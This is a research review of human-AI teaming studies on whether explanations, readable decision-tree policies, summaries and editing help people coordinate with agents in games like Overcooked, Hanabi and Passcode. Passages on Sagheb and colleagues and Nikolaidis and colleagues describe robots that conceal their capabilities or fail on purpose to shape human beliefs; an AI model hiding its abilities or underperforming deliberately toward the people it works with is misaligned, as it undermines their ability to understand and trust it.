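Fernandes and Sardinha repeated part of this test in 2026 with an agent that used a learned policy and could do everything the player could. Their 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds in the Counter Circuit kitchen of Overcooked-AI. Fourteen had no explanations, 14 read short messages about the agent's current subtask, and 10 heard the same messages.

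Players with explanations averaged 114 points, and players without them averaged 125. This difference was moderate (d = −0.51, about half a standard deviation) but not significant (p = 0.14). Players with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference was also not quite significant (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations help people adapt to an agent, even if they don't help immediately.

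Their figures can also be read less favourably. If scores rose in a straight line with these averages and slopes, players without explanations went from about 118 points to 132, and players with explanations from about 100 to 128. The players with explanations would then have improved faster but started lower, and would still have been behind after four rounds. The messages may have hindered players less as they got used to them, or the groups may have differed by chance. The study could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.86 standard deviations or more.

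Players didn't read some of the written messages. One player, who had been watching the middle of the screen, noticed the text at the bottom only in the last round, which was also that player's best. Everyone in the audio group noticed the speech, and it didn't raise reported workload, but this group felt a weaker bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the text group and 4.7 for players with a silent agent (p = 0.003).

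Fernandes and Sardinha blame the agent's tendency to drop subtasks it had just announced. Players took the announcements as commitments, and easily noticed when the agent broke a spoken one. The quality of the synthetic voice also varied between computers, which may have contributed. These ratings contrast with the 2021 results, where people felt closer to the agent when they had explanations. They also show how the fourth condition can fail, because a player can't plan around an intention that the agent may drop a moment later. A decision tree has an advantage over a status explanation here because it shows which changes in the kitchen will make the agent switch subtasks.

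*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that players had trouble attending to messages. The researchers tested 68 people in a real-time burger-making game based on *Overcooked*, with an agent controlled by a large language model. Depending on the group, both partners, only the agent, only the person, or neither could send messages. Everyone played three rounds with each of two versions of the agent, and the researchers kept the best score with each version.

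Teams did best when neither the person nor the agent could send messages, averaging about 179 points. They averaged 172 when only the person could send messages, 169 when only the agent could, and 164 when both could. Most people who received messages found them hard to follow while playing and watched what the agent did instead. Those who did read them said the messages saved them from starting jobs the agent had already claimed.

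This experiment tested brief statements of intention, not a displayed policy. The comparison most relevant to explanations is between silent teams and teams in which only the agent sent messages. Their scores differed by about 10 points, less than half a standard deviation. Two-way messaging also required people to click buttons while controlling a chef, which most avoided by sending almost nothing.

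Other experiments have been more encouraging. According to Fernandes and Sardinha's review, Mercado and colleagues found in 2016 that a more transparent assistant for operating unmanned vehicles raised trust and performance. In 2024, Wang, Chen and Liu added a quick-to-read arrow display to *Overcooked*, which also improved coordination. But Harbers and colleagues found in 2011 that explanations made teamwork feel better without improving the result.

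### Explaining only when it is worth the effort

If most looks at a display reveal nothing new, a designer can try to show an explanation only when the player needs one. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, proposed this for Mastermind, a game in which the player has to find a hidden four-colour code. A robot suggests guesses, some of them poor, and the player accepts or rejects each one. From these choices the robot estimates the player's skill and trust. It then picks the action with the highest value of

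R = α · (extra progress from the robot's help) − β · (effort of evaluating the robot's action)

where α and β set the importance of each part. A long explanation is worthwhile only if the robot expects it to improve the player's guess enough to justify the effort.

The proposal came with preliminary data from 36 people, who played with no help, with suggestions alone, and with suggestions plus one type of explanation. Explanations of which factors had mattered most to a suggestion led strong players to accept fewer bad suggestions and reject fewer good ones, but led weaker players only to reject fewer good ones. The experiment did not yet include a robot that chose when to explain.

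A year later, the same group tested an adaptive robot in a different game. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), people steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The robot could block a move or replace it with its own. It identified slippery squares correctly 75% of the time whether or not there was fog, while the person was correct 40% of the time in fog and 90% in clear conditions.

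The first study compared five styles of help, with 29 people in the analysis. The robot did nothing, interrupted, interrupted and explained, took control, or took control and explained. Teams scored better when the robot intervened, and best when it took control, but adding an explanation to either did not significantly improve the score. Most people still preferred the robot that interrupted and explained, and liked least the one that took control without explaining. A player who is stopped can already infer that the robot classed the move as dangerous, so the explanation may have added little. Natarajan and colleagues similarly suggest that the task was too simple for explanations to matter. They also calculate that the study had low statistical power (0.37), so it could have missed a real benefit.

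In the second study, the robot learned how readily each player complied with it and used this to decide whether and how to intervene, and whether to explain. In an analysis of 25 people, this robot scored significantly higher than one with fixed rules, and 68% of the participants liked it best. The result supports adapting to the player, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the adaptive robot also chose different moments to interrupt or take over. To test timed explanations, researchers would have to keep the robot's interventions the same and vary only when it explains them.

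Careful timing may not be enough to raise scores. Fernandes and Sardinha limited their messages to useful moments and still found no gain.

### Correcting a player's misunderstanding

Another approach is to speak only when the player seems to have misunderstood something. In 2019, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that treats a bad move as a sign that the player doesn't know part of the task's reward function. The robot works out what is missing in four steps:

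1. It considers many versions of the reward function, each leaving out different parts, and calculates how a competent player would act under each.
2. It compares these predictions with the player's actual moves and picks the version that fits best.
3. It simulates the rest of the game to see where that version would lead.
4. It adds back one missing part at a time, finds the one that would improve the outcome most, and tells the player about it if the benefit justifies an interruption.

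Suppose a grid has a 10-point reward in the top-left corner and a 100-point reward in the top-right. If a player can reach either one equally easily but heads left, they probably don't know about the 100-point reward. The robot can tell them about it and leave out what they already seem to know.

Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with a physical robot arm and 26 people, who played a version of Sudoku with coloured blocks. The person and the robot filled opposite halves of a six-by-six board, and neither could move a block after placing it. When a player was about to make a move that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot warned them that it would. For half of the players who received warnings, the robot also named the rule they would eventually break.

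Eight of 10 games ended in failure when the robot gave only a warning, compared with 2 of 10 when it also gave a reason. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.02. The researchers hadn't expected this result, since both groups received a warning before the mistake. Players who heard only the warning wrote that they hadn't trusted it without a reason, because the move looked legal to them. Of the two who failed despite hearing a reason, one had been too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot was saying, and the other had started to think of it as a competitor. Players also rated the robot as significantly more helpful when it gave reasons, but not significantly more intelligent.

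This is the clearest gain in team performance among these experiments, and the set-up satisfied all four conditions unusually well. Players had to put each block in a staging area and do a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave the robot time to speak. Players in a busy kitchen don't get that pause. The robot warned players about a mistake they were about to make, so the warning was probably new to them, and they could still put the block back.

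The robot was also explaining the rules of the task, not its own policy. To coach someone about its policy, an agent would have to infer what the player wrongly believes about it. For example, if a player keeps fetching dishes when the tree has the agent fetch one, the agent could show just that branch. The method would need a lot of computation in a complicated task, because a reward function with n parts has 2ⁿ possible versions, or 1,024 for ten parts. It also accounts only for rewards the player doesn't know about, not for ones the player has imagined.

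### When a robot does better to reveal less

The most direct challenge to transparency comes from game theory. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey studied teams in which the person and the robot share a goal, but the person doesn't know what the robot can do and can learn this only from its actions. They proved that the best policy is sometimes *opaque*, meaning that the person ends up with the same belief about the robot's abilities whether it is capable or limited.

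In the paper's main example, a person and a robot jointly move along a line from 0 to 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. Ending at 0 earns 1 point, ending at 2 earns 2 points, and ending anywhere else earns nothing. At each step, the person can move the pair by 0.2 and the robot can move it by 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a limited one can only push left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

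With a capable robot, the pair can cover 0.3 per step, so reaching 2 takes all five steps. With a limited robot, heading right would get them only as far as 1.1. Always heading right is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while heading left guarantees 1 point. A capable robot could push right to show that it is capable, but the person would need to be more than 50% sure of this before heading for the farther goal. If the person's belief rises only a little with each step, there isn't enough time to change their mind, and the capable robot does best by pushing left, as a limited robot would.

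Sagheb and colleagues found in simulations that when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, opacity was the best choice more often and revealing actions helped less often.

Two studies compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which received a bonus for revealing actions. In the first, 30 people shared control of a simulated car online for three steps at a time. Teams scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher with the opaque robot (t(179) = 2.62). In the second, 13 people built block towers with a robot arm. They correctly identified the type of robot 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing, yet they scored higher with the opaque one. Neither study found a clear preference for either type.

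The tower result is less of a problem for readable policies than it first appears. In a cooperative game, a player usually needs to know what their partner will do next. Here, teams gained points when both partners picked the same block, and the opaque robot picked the same blocks whatever its type. People knew less about its abilities, but Sagheb and colleagues suggest they may have found its next action easier to predict.

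Displaying information also avoids the drawback that makes opacity worthwhile in the example on the line. If the person learned from a label at the start which robot they had, the team would earn 2 points in the 20% of games with a capable robot and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1 for the opaque robot. A policy display can offer the same advantage if the player learns the policy before the clock starts.

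## What people learn about an agent from repeated play alone

A player who never sees an agent's policy still learns something about the agent in every round, and reading the policy may add little. In the surveillance game of Bowers and colleagues, people who had practised with the agent predicted its behaviour as well as people who had read about it.

How much players learn from repeated play depends on which situations come up. If a situation arises in 10% of rounds, the chance that a player has never seen it is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% after five rounds and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% after ten. Players also need many observations to learn the probabilities behind an agent's random choices. Suppose an agent fetches a dish 70% of the time in a certain state, a figure that someone with the agent's decision tree could read directly from a leaf. A player who has only watched ten such choices can estimate it to within a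 standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14, so they might reasonably put it at 55% or 85%.

What players learn about an agent also depends on their own habits. Someone who leaves all the onions to the agent could play 50 rounds without finding out what it does when its partner is holding an onion.

### Predictable and readable agents

An agent is *predictable* if people who have watched it can forecast what it will do, and *readable* if people can work out from its written policy how it chooses its actions. A neural network that always carries soup along the same path is predictable after a few trips, although nobody can read its policy. A decision tree with a leaf that chooses between two actions with equal probability is easy to read, but readers can't predict which action it will take at that leaf.

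Robotics researchers also use the word *legible* for behaviour that expresses an agent's intent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, take the term from work on robot motion by Dragan and colleagues, who argue that legibility and predictability can conflict. For example, an onion dispenser and a stack of dishes might sit side by side at the far end of a kitchen. If the agent walks straight ahead, as most people would expect, its partner can't tell which item it wants until the last step. If it swings wide towards the dishes from the start, its partner can tell much sooner, even though the path is odd.

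People can judge both qualities without seeing any policy, so players who agree that they "understand the agent's intentions" may know nothing about its rules.

### Passcode: more rounds and more wins

In the cooperative word game *Passcode*, one player knows a target word and gives one-word hints, and the other tries to guess it. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) examines the mental models (internal pictures of how an agent behaves) that people formed of WordBot, a neural network trained to give the hints.

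The researchers first had to establish what an accurate picture of WordBot would contain, and its design was a poor guide. The network had access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers therefore analysed records of its games and found, for example, that it carried nothing over from one round to the next and rarely changed its hints in response to a wrong guess.

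In the first study, 11 people recruited from IBM played with the agent, WordBot, alone or in pairs while thinking aloud. They played five games as the guesser and five as the hint-giver. Gero and colleagues sorted 100 of the players' remarks by theme. The largest group, 18%, concerned surprising moves by the agent. Some players made up reasons for hints that were plainly unhelpful. Others immediately blamed the agent and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it. Players often revised their view of WordBot when the game revealed the target word and they could see what the hints had meant.

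In the second study, 89 people played online, guessing while WordBot gave the hints. Each played either five or ten rounds and then rated statements about the agent. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no evidence that five extra rounds made people's understanding of the agent more accurate.

Winning was a better guide than experience. Gero and colleagues called players "winners" if they won at least the median number of rounds and "losers" otherwise. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

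| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | Rarely |
| Remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | No |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 11% of hints |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.62 | 29% of hints |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 | No |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.09 | 35% of hints bad |
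| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 11% of hints bad |

Losers overestimated WordBot's memory and its ability to adapt. But they also agreed more strongly with all seven statements, including the one about food, where agreeing is roughly correct. Some of the difference may come from a general tendency to credit the agent with more ability, or simply to agree. A Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.007, slightly below the smallest reported p-values.

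Even if the difference is real, the cause could run in either direction. Understanding WordBot could help a player win, because someone who expects it to adjust will treat the second hint as a comment on their first guess and look for a connection that isn't there. But the survey came after the games, so losing could also have shaped the beliefs. People who keep failing may decide the agent has a strategy too clever for them to see. One think-aloud player worried about feeling bad "if there was a pattern that we were totally missing".

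A third factor, such as paying close attention, could lead players both to form accurate beliefs and to win. Gero and colleagues found that age, education, being a native English speaker, and familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning did not predict how often people won, which makes some possible third factors less likely. An experimenter could test whether accurate beliefs help people win by telling a random half of the players beforehand that WordBot ignores wrong guesses and seeing whether they win more than the others.

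Players may have shown no improvement between five and ten rounds because ten rounds, with at most five guesses each, give little evidence about an agent that uses a new word every time. They may also have learned things that the surveys missed. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) points out that these findings rest on think-aloud and survey data, and argues that researchers should look for mental models in the gameplay itself. For instance, a player might start guessing opposites after a puzzling hint without ever coming to believe that WordBot gives many antonyms.

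### Hanabi: equal scores and unequal ratings

Two-player Hanabi uses a deck of 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards that only their partner can see, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, up to 25. Understanding the partner is unusually important because hints are scarce, so players have to work out why their partner chose a particular hint at that moment.

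Siu, Peña and colleagues compared two of the strongest Hanabi agents available at the time. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned its policy through reinforcement learning, with an objective designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each agent. The order varied, and nobody knew which agent they were playing with.

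Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but they rose over the session. The clearest increase was between the first set of three games and the second (p = 0.009), while the increase from game to game within a set was just short of significance (p = 0.061). The researchers interpret both increases as learning. But players changed agents between the sets, so the increase between sets can't come from getting to know one agent. Players were probably getting better at the game, at using the interface, or at playing with programs in general.

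Players' opinions were much less even than the scores. When participants compared the two agents directly at the end, they significantly preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about agent quality, including which one they understood better and which was more reliable. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear preference. One player scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

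The ratings after individual games were more mixed:

- **Understanding the agent's intentions.** The difference between the agents depended on experience (p = 0.024). The 10 less experienced players rated the two about the same, while the 19 who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower.
- **Reliability.** More experienced players were readier to say that an agent was not a reliable teammate (p = 0.002), but the ratings did not differ significantly between the agents.

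Experienced and less experienced players differed by more than one standard deviation in how well they understood Other-Play. The test has 85 degrees of freedom, which fits 29 people giving three ratings each, with all 87 ratings analysed as if they came from different people. Treating them that way makes the result look more certain than it is. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner takes this advantage away. Some players gave up on Other-Play after it ignored several of their hints.

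Participants never saw SmartBot's rules, although a person could write them down, so this study isn't evidence for readable policies. Players saw only how the two agents played, and they preferred the one whose behaviour made more sense to them. The experiment doesn't show whether reading SmartBot's rules would have helped, or whether players would have liked a learned agent just as much if it had followed human conventions. Because it tested only one agent of each type, it also can't separate the effect of hand-written rules from the other differences between the two programs.

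### When the agent adapts too

SmartBot and Other-Play each followed a fixed policy. An agent can instead adapt to the person it is playing with, which makes it harder for that person to learn what to expect.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind for *Overcooked*. CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, uses the same type of neural network as a language model. Its training data came from agents that had learned the best response to partners with unusual preferences, such as not picking up dishes. During play, CooT receives a record of its last five rounds with the current partner and predicts what a best-responding agent would do. The network's parameters stay fixed, but its actions change as the record changes.

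The researchers tested the agent and three others with 36 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Each person played 32 rounds, eight in a row with each agent, and rated each agent after its eight rounds. The order of the agents was random. Two of the other agents, MEP and HSP, had trained with varied populations of partners, and the third had learned by imitating recorded play.

| Agent | Average points | Collaboration | Adaptivity | Chosen as best |
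|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 people |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 people |
| Imitation | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 people |

CooT came first on every measure, although its margin of error for points overlaps with MEP's. Participants rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than MEP, even though MEP has no comparable record of earlier rounds. People seem to have trouble telling whether an agent is adapting to them or they are adapting to it. The scores don't show which happened either, because they combine what both partners learned. Wang and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict any of the agents.

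A player facing a fixed agent is trying to learn π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. For an agent like CooT, the probability is π(a | s, h), where h is the record of recent rounds. Suppose you fetch onions for five rounds and the agent gradually takes over the dishes. You conclude that it fetches dishes, which is true for now. If you then start fetching dishes yourself, the agent's record slowly fills with rounds of you carrying dishes, and it may switch to onions. Your conclusion would then be wrong because your change of plan changed the agent's behavior.

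In tests with simulated partners, CooT took between one and six rounds (3.67 on average) to reach its usual score after a partner with a different preference replaced the original one. A person paired with CooT for eight rounds could therefore see its behaviour change noticeably within a single block. CooT also has difficulty with old evidence. Its performance improved as the record grew to five rounds and then declined with longer records, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information about the partner.

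A readable policy could avoid part of this problem if its tree included the history of play. A node might test whether the partner has fetched most of the dishes in the last five rounds. The tree would stay the same while the agent's behaviour changed, and a player could see what would trigger the change. CooT has no such tree. If designers instead gave an adaptive agent a new tree every few rounds, players would have to notice and learn the changes each time.

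### Beliefs that play does not correct

A player can hold a false belief about even a fixed agent for a long time if nothing in the game contradicts it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath et al., 2017) illustrates this with a physical robot that clears a table with a person over several rounds. The robot has two weaknesses that the person doesn't know about. It can't locate a green bin, so when it reaches for a nearby bottle, it may hit that bin and push another one off the table. It also can't lift the bottle farthest from its base, because that bottle is full of water.

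In their model, the person has a table of the rewards they expect from each combination of robot and human actions, and some entries are wrong. Each time the robot takes an action, the person learns the true rewards for that action with probability α and learns nothing about the others. After the robot has taken the action n times, the probability that the person understands it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.5, this value is 87.5% after three attempts, but it stays at zero for an action that the robot never takes. Someone who has seen the bin fall will move a bin out of the way next time, but has no reason to empty the heavy bottle.

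The team can therefore score more if the robot fails early on purpose. Suppose a familiar action earns 5 points per round, while another earns nothing until the person has seen it fail once, and 8 points per round after that. Over T rounds, the first earns 5T points and the second earns 8(T − 1), so the deliberate failure is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain. In an experiment, teams did significantly better when the robot planned with this model than when it assumed that people would adapt to it completely.

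The model probably makes people's learning look more orderly than it is. A person who sees a robot knock a bin off the table may start to doubt everything it does, including actions it performs well. Players can also prevent themselves from learning. Someone convinced that the AI chef never delivers soup will deliver every soup themselves, and so never see that it would have done so.

*Unveiling the Dynamics of Human Decision-Making* (Kumar, Huang and Yao, 2024) also proposes false beliefs as one possible reason for choices that looked irrational, in this case among people learning a pick-and-place task together with a robot arm. The researchers sorted participants' behaviour into three types: exploring to decode the robot's strategy, reacting to each move as it came, and concentrating on the score. They drew up these types after the experiment and inferred the beliefs from behaviour, so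 the study is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how common false beliefs are. It does suggest that people given the same robot may gather quite different evidence about it, because a player who explores will see the robot take actions that a player focused on the score never sees.

### Learning from chosen examples

A designer can choose which situations people see instead of leaving it to chance. A *policy summary* is a small set of demonstrations, each showing a state and the agent's action in it, chosen so that people can predict what the agent will do in states they haven't seen. The World Economic Forum's *How to help humans understand robots* (2022) describes a review of 35 papers on human-robot teaching. According to one theory of learning used in the review, well-chosen variation can reveal ideas that people would otherwise find hard to notice, which is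 a reason to expect policy summaries to work.

Suppose a player is unsure whether an agent fetches a dish whenever a soup is ready, or only when the player is holding an onion. A demonstration with a ready soup and an onion in the player's hands is useless, because both rules lead to a dish. A demonstration with a ready soup and empty hands separates them. Some summary programs find such examples by treating the viewer as a Bayesian learner with a belief b(πᵢ) in each candidate policy πᵢ. After seeing action a in state s, the viewer's belief becomes

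b(πᵢ | s, a) ∝ πᵢ(a | s) · b(πᵢ)

and the program picks the examples that most increase belief in the true policy. In the onion-or-dish case, the useful demonstration raises it from 0.5 to 1 and the other leaves it at 0.5.

*Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024) tested summaries of a robot's policy, using a physical robot that sorts tall blocks into one bin and small blocks into another. The robot picks up tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green. Participants could watch examples chosen by the program or set up their own. In a pilot study, six people averaged 45.3 out of 50 on a test of predicting what the robot would do. The main experiment had 24 participants, some of whom used only an animated robot while the others could also use the real one.

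| | Animation only | Animation and real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Examples viewed | 46.5 | 53.7 animated, 10.2 real |
| Learning time | 3.4 minutes | 5.3 minutes animated, 8.2 real |
| Correct in familiar situations | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in unfamiliar situations | 75% | 81% |

The familiar situations were arrangements of blocks that the robot's designers had planned for. People predicted the robot almost perfectly in these situations after seeing examples from fewer than 0.1% of the task's roughly 80,000 possible states. The unfamiliar situations included strange objects, two blocks in one place and changes in lighting. The real robot's advantage there was not significant (p = 0.20), perhaps because people could guess that it would ignore anything it didn't recognise.

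If less than four minutes of animation is enough for people to predict the robot with 97% accuracy, a readable policy such as a printed tree could hardly improve accuracy on familiar cases. Its advantage would have to be in speed or in how long people remember it. However, the robot's rule is short and sensible, and an irregular one would be harder to infer from examples. The experiment also had no group that watched randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show how much selecting the examples helped. Participants only predicted what the robot would do and didn't work with it.

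Unlike a written policy, demonstrations on a real robot can show people what it fails to detect. The robot estimates the state from its cameras and then applies its policy to that estimate. A tree shows only how the robot acts on that estimate, so without demonstrations people would have to be told what it misses. Participants seemed to understand this. One offered the robot a green packet of gum and green markers in place of green blocks, and another put a shoe on the table.

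Describing the robot's goal without its detailed rules was less effective. In *PPS* (2024), Qian, Huang and Unhelkar told 33 people online, in a sentence or so, what a simulated robot was trying to do, such as go to the closest door but avoid door 4. When asked for the robot's next move in 12 situations, they averaged 6.0 correct answers in a navigation task and 9.1 in a rescue task. They may not all have been paying attention, and the descriptions left out details such as whether the robot moves forward before it turns. A complete tree would include those details, so the result shows only the limits of stating a goal.

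In a second experiment, the same researchers studied how people relearn an agent's policy after it changes. Thirty people at a university saw six examples of a robot's behaviour, heard that a software update might have altered it, and then saw six examples of the new policy. For half of them, the program used their answers to short quizzes to estimate what they believed, then chose examples to correct those beliefs. The other half took the same quizzes, but their answers didn't affect which examples they saw. On questions about the robot's goals and priorities, the group with personalised examples scored 86% in the navigation task and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the other group. Old beliefs can evidently interfere with learning a new policy, and it helps to know which ones a person holds.

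Summaries can also help people decide when to step in. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built a simulated driving agent that drove well in three lanes but followed a crude policy in the leftmost one. To score a summary, they trained a program only on its examples and measured how well the program predicted the agent elsewhere. Each of 160 participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then chose which of two situations called for a human to take over. Those who saw a high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02).

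An earlier pilot study by Menkes and colleagues showed that a few examples can mislead people. When a summary included a collision, people tended to match it with other agents that crashed, even if those agents drove at different speeds and changed lanes differently. Similarly, in ordinary play, one spectacular mistake may shape a person's picture of a teammate more than many uneventful rounds.

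## Repeated play with a policy the user can read and edit

Designers can let people read an agent's policy instead of relying on demonstrations to teach it. Between rounds, people have time to read the policy and even edit it. Paleja and colleagues tried both in their 2024 experiment with Overcooked-AI. Few studies come as close to testing every step from a readable policy to a better team, because the agent had learned its policy, people played with it repeatedly, and one group played with the same agent without ever seeing its decision tree.

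### Partners that work alone

The researchers began with two case studies of existing agents. One was the Coordination Ring game described earlier, in which an agent from Carroll's group froze for most of the round when a person tried to pass ingredients across the counter. The agent had trained with simulated partners modelled on recorded human play, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that the recordings may not have included this strategy. One demonstration can't show how often agents freeze. But the person couldn't find out why the agent had stopped or tell it what to do instead, and a readable policy might solve both problems.

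The other was the Optional Collaboration kitchen, where two scripted chefs scored 408 by sharing ingredients and 306 by working apart. These totals include bonuses of 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a soup. With three ingredients per soup, a mixed soup of onions and tomatoes is worth 67 points with bonuses, and a single-ingredient soup is worth 47. Each team therefore probably made about six soups, and the sharing team scored higher because its soups were worth more.

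The researchers then trained a neural network for this kitchen using *Fictitious Co-Play*, a method that Strouse and colleagues published in 2021. The method trains an agent with a varied population of simulated partners to prepare it for unfamiliar ones. The network averaged 295 points with a simulated partner, slightly less than the scripted chefs that worked apart.

Paleja and colleagues think agents learned to do everything themselves because of their practice partners. The researchers had trained 32 partners and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training, for 96 in all. The 32 earliest versions acted at random, and an agent that waits for a random partner to pass it a tomato may wait all round. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by leaving the random partners out.

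### Five groups and two kitchens

Fifty people aged 18 to 32, most from engineering, took part at a university. After a tutorial with a randomly acting agent, each person played four rounds in Forced Coordination, where a barrier separates the chefs, and four in Optional Collaboration. The order of the kitchens was random. The researchers told everyone to aim for the highest possible score in the fourth round, which gave them a reason to experiment in the first three.

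The researchers assigned ten people at random to each of five groups:

| Group | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person changed the tree and then saw the result |
| Adapting agent | Tree | The agent retrained for five minutes, and the person saw the new tree |
| View only | Tree, fixed | The person saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed tree | The person saw a plain page |
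| Network | Fictitious Co-Play network, fixed | The person saw a plain page |

The paper calls the editing condition *human-led policy modification*. People edited a diagram of the tree with no time limit. They could add or remove questions, change which fact a question asked about, and change the actions at a leaf or their probabilities. The tree could be at most four questions deep, with up to 16 leaves.

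As an invented example, suppose a player in Optional Collaboration wants the agent to supply tomatoes. They could add the question "is the agent holding a tomato?" and set the "yes" leaf to "place ingredient on counter". They couldn't make the agent use whichever counter is nearer to the player, because the tree's 13 yes-or-no facts don't include anyone's position.

With the adapting agent, which the paper calls *AI-led policy modification*, a program used the latest play to update a model of the person and then trained the agent with that model. This update had five minutes, whereas each agent's original training took roughly 12 hours. If the new policy did worse in simulated play with the model, the agent kept the old one, so some people may have seen the same tree several times. The condition tests what an agent can learn about its partner in five minutes and provides little evidence about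 adaptation in general.

Of the study's comparisons, the one between the view-only and hidden-tree groups best isolates a single difference, because both groups played with an identical agent and only the view-only group saw how it worked. The comparison between editing and viewing is harder to interpret, because editors could change the agent but also had to think harder about the tree, and after their first edit they played with a different agent. The adapting agent also changed, but the person didn't decide how, so comparing it with the view-only group shows whether a brief automatic adjustment helps.

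The network differs from the trees in training as well as readability. The researchers trained each tree alongside a single partner that was learning at the same time, but they trained the network with 96 partners. If teams do better with the network, the cause could be the neural network itself, the larger number of training partners, or both. A tree trained with the same 96 partners would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

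### Scores

The main analysis uses each person's best score from the four rounds in a kitchen. The table also includes the final-round analysis from the paper's appendix and a test of whether each group improved.

| Measure | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four rounds | Network beat all four tree groups | Network and editing each beat the adapting agent, view only and hidden tree |
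| Final round | Network beat editing, view only and hidden tree | Network beat the adapting agent, view only and hidden tree; editing beat view only |
| Improvement from first to fourth round | None significant | Editing and the adapting agent improved |

Seeing the tree produced no measurable gain in either kitchen. In Optional Collaboration, the editors' best scores were significantly higher than those of the three other tree groups (p < 0.05 for each), as were the network group's (p < 0.001 for each). The network group did not score significantly higher than the editors there, but this doesn't mean the two were equal. No group came close to the 408 points scored by the scripted chefs who shared.

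The differences between groups were large. Judging by the test statistics, a person's group accounts for about 41% of the variation in how people ranked in Forced Coordination and 61% in Optional Collaboration.

The evidence for editing is weaker in the final round, where editors beat only the view-only group. Using the best of four rounds favors groups whose scores vary more between rounds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so a group with a standard deviation of 40 points gains about 20 points more than a group with a standard deviation of 20, even if their typical rounds are equally good. Editors kept changing their agent, so their scores may well have varied more. Final-round scores don't have this problem, and the final round was the one everybody was trying to do well in.

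In Forced Coordination, editing seems to have suited a few people very well and most people badly. Paleja and colleagues compared the groups with Dunn's test, which uses their average ranks. When groups are the same size, a smaller p-value means a wider gap in rank. People playing with the network ranked higher than those who could edit the policy (p < 0.001), those with the adapting agent or view only (p < 0.01 for each), and those with the hidden tree (p < 0.05). By this measure, the editors ranked lowest. Yet the researchers also report that several editors did better in rounds three and four than anyone playing with the network. For both to be true, most of the other editors must have done poorly.

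In Optional Collaboration, improvement was consistent within the editing group and the adapting-agent group. Both improved significantly (p < 0.01) on a test of each person's change from the first round to the fourth. With ten people, that test can give p < 0.01 only if no more than two of them got worse. However, the researchers tested each group separately. One group can improve significantly and another fall just short even if the real difference between them is small, so these tests don't establish that editors improved more than people who only viewed the tree. For example, the adapting-agent group improved significantly, but its scores were not significantly better than those of the people with a fixed tree.

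### Why seeing the tree may not have helped

Paleja and colleagues conclude that visualising the tree "did not provide any direct objective benefits". That is accurate as a description of their results, but groups of ten can easily miss a benefit. For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference a study can reliably find is roughly

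(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/10) ≈ 1.25 standard deviations

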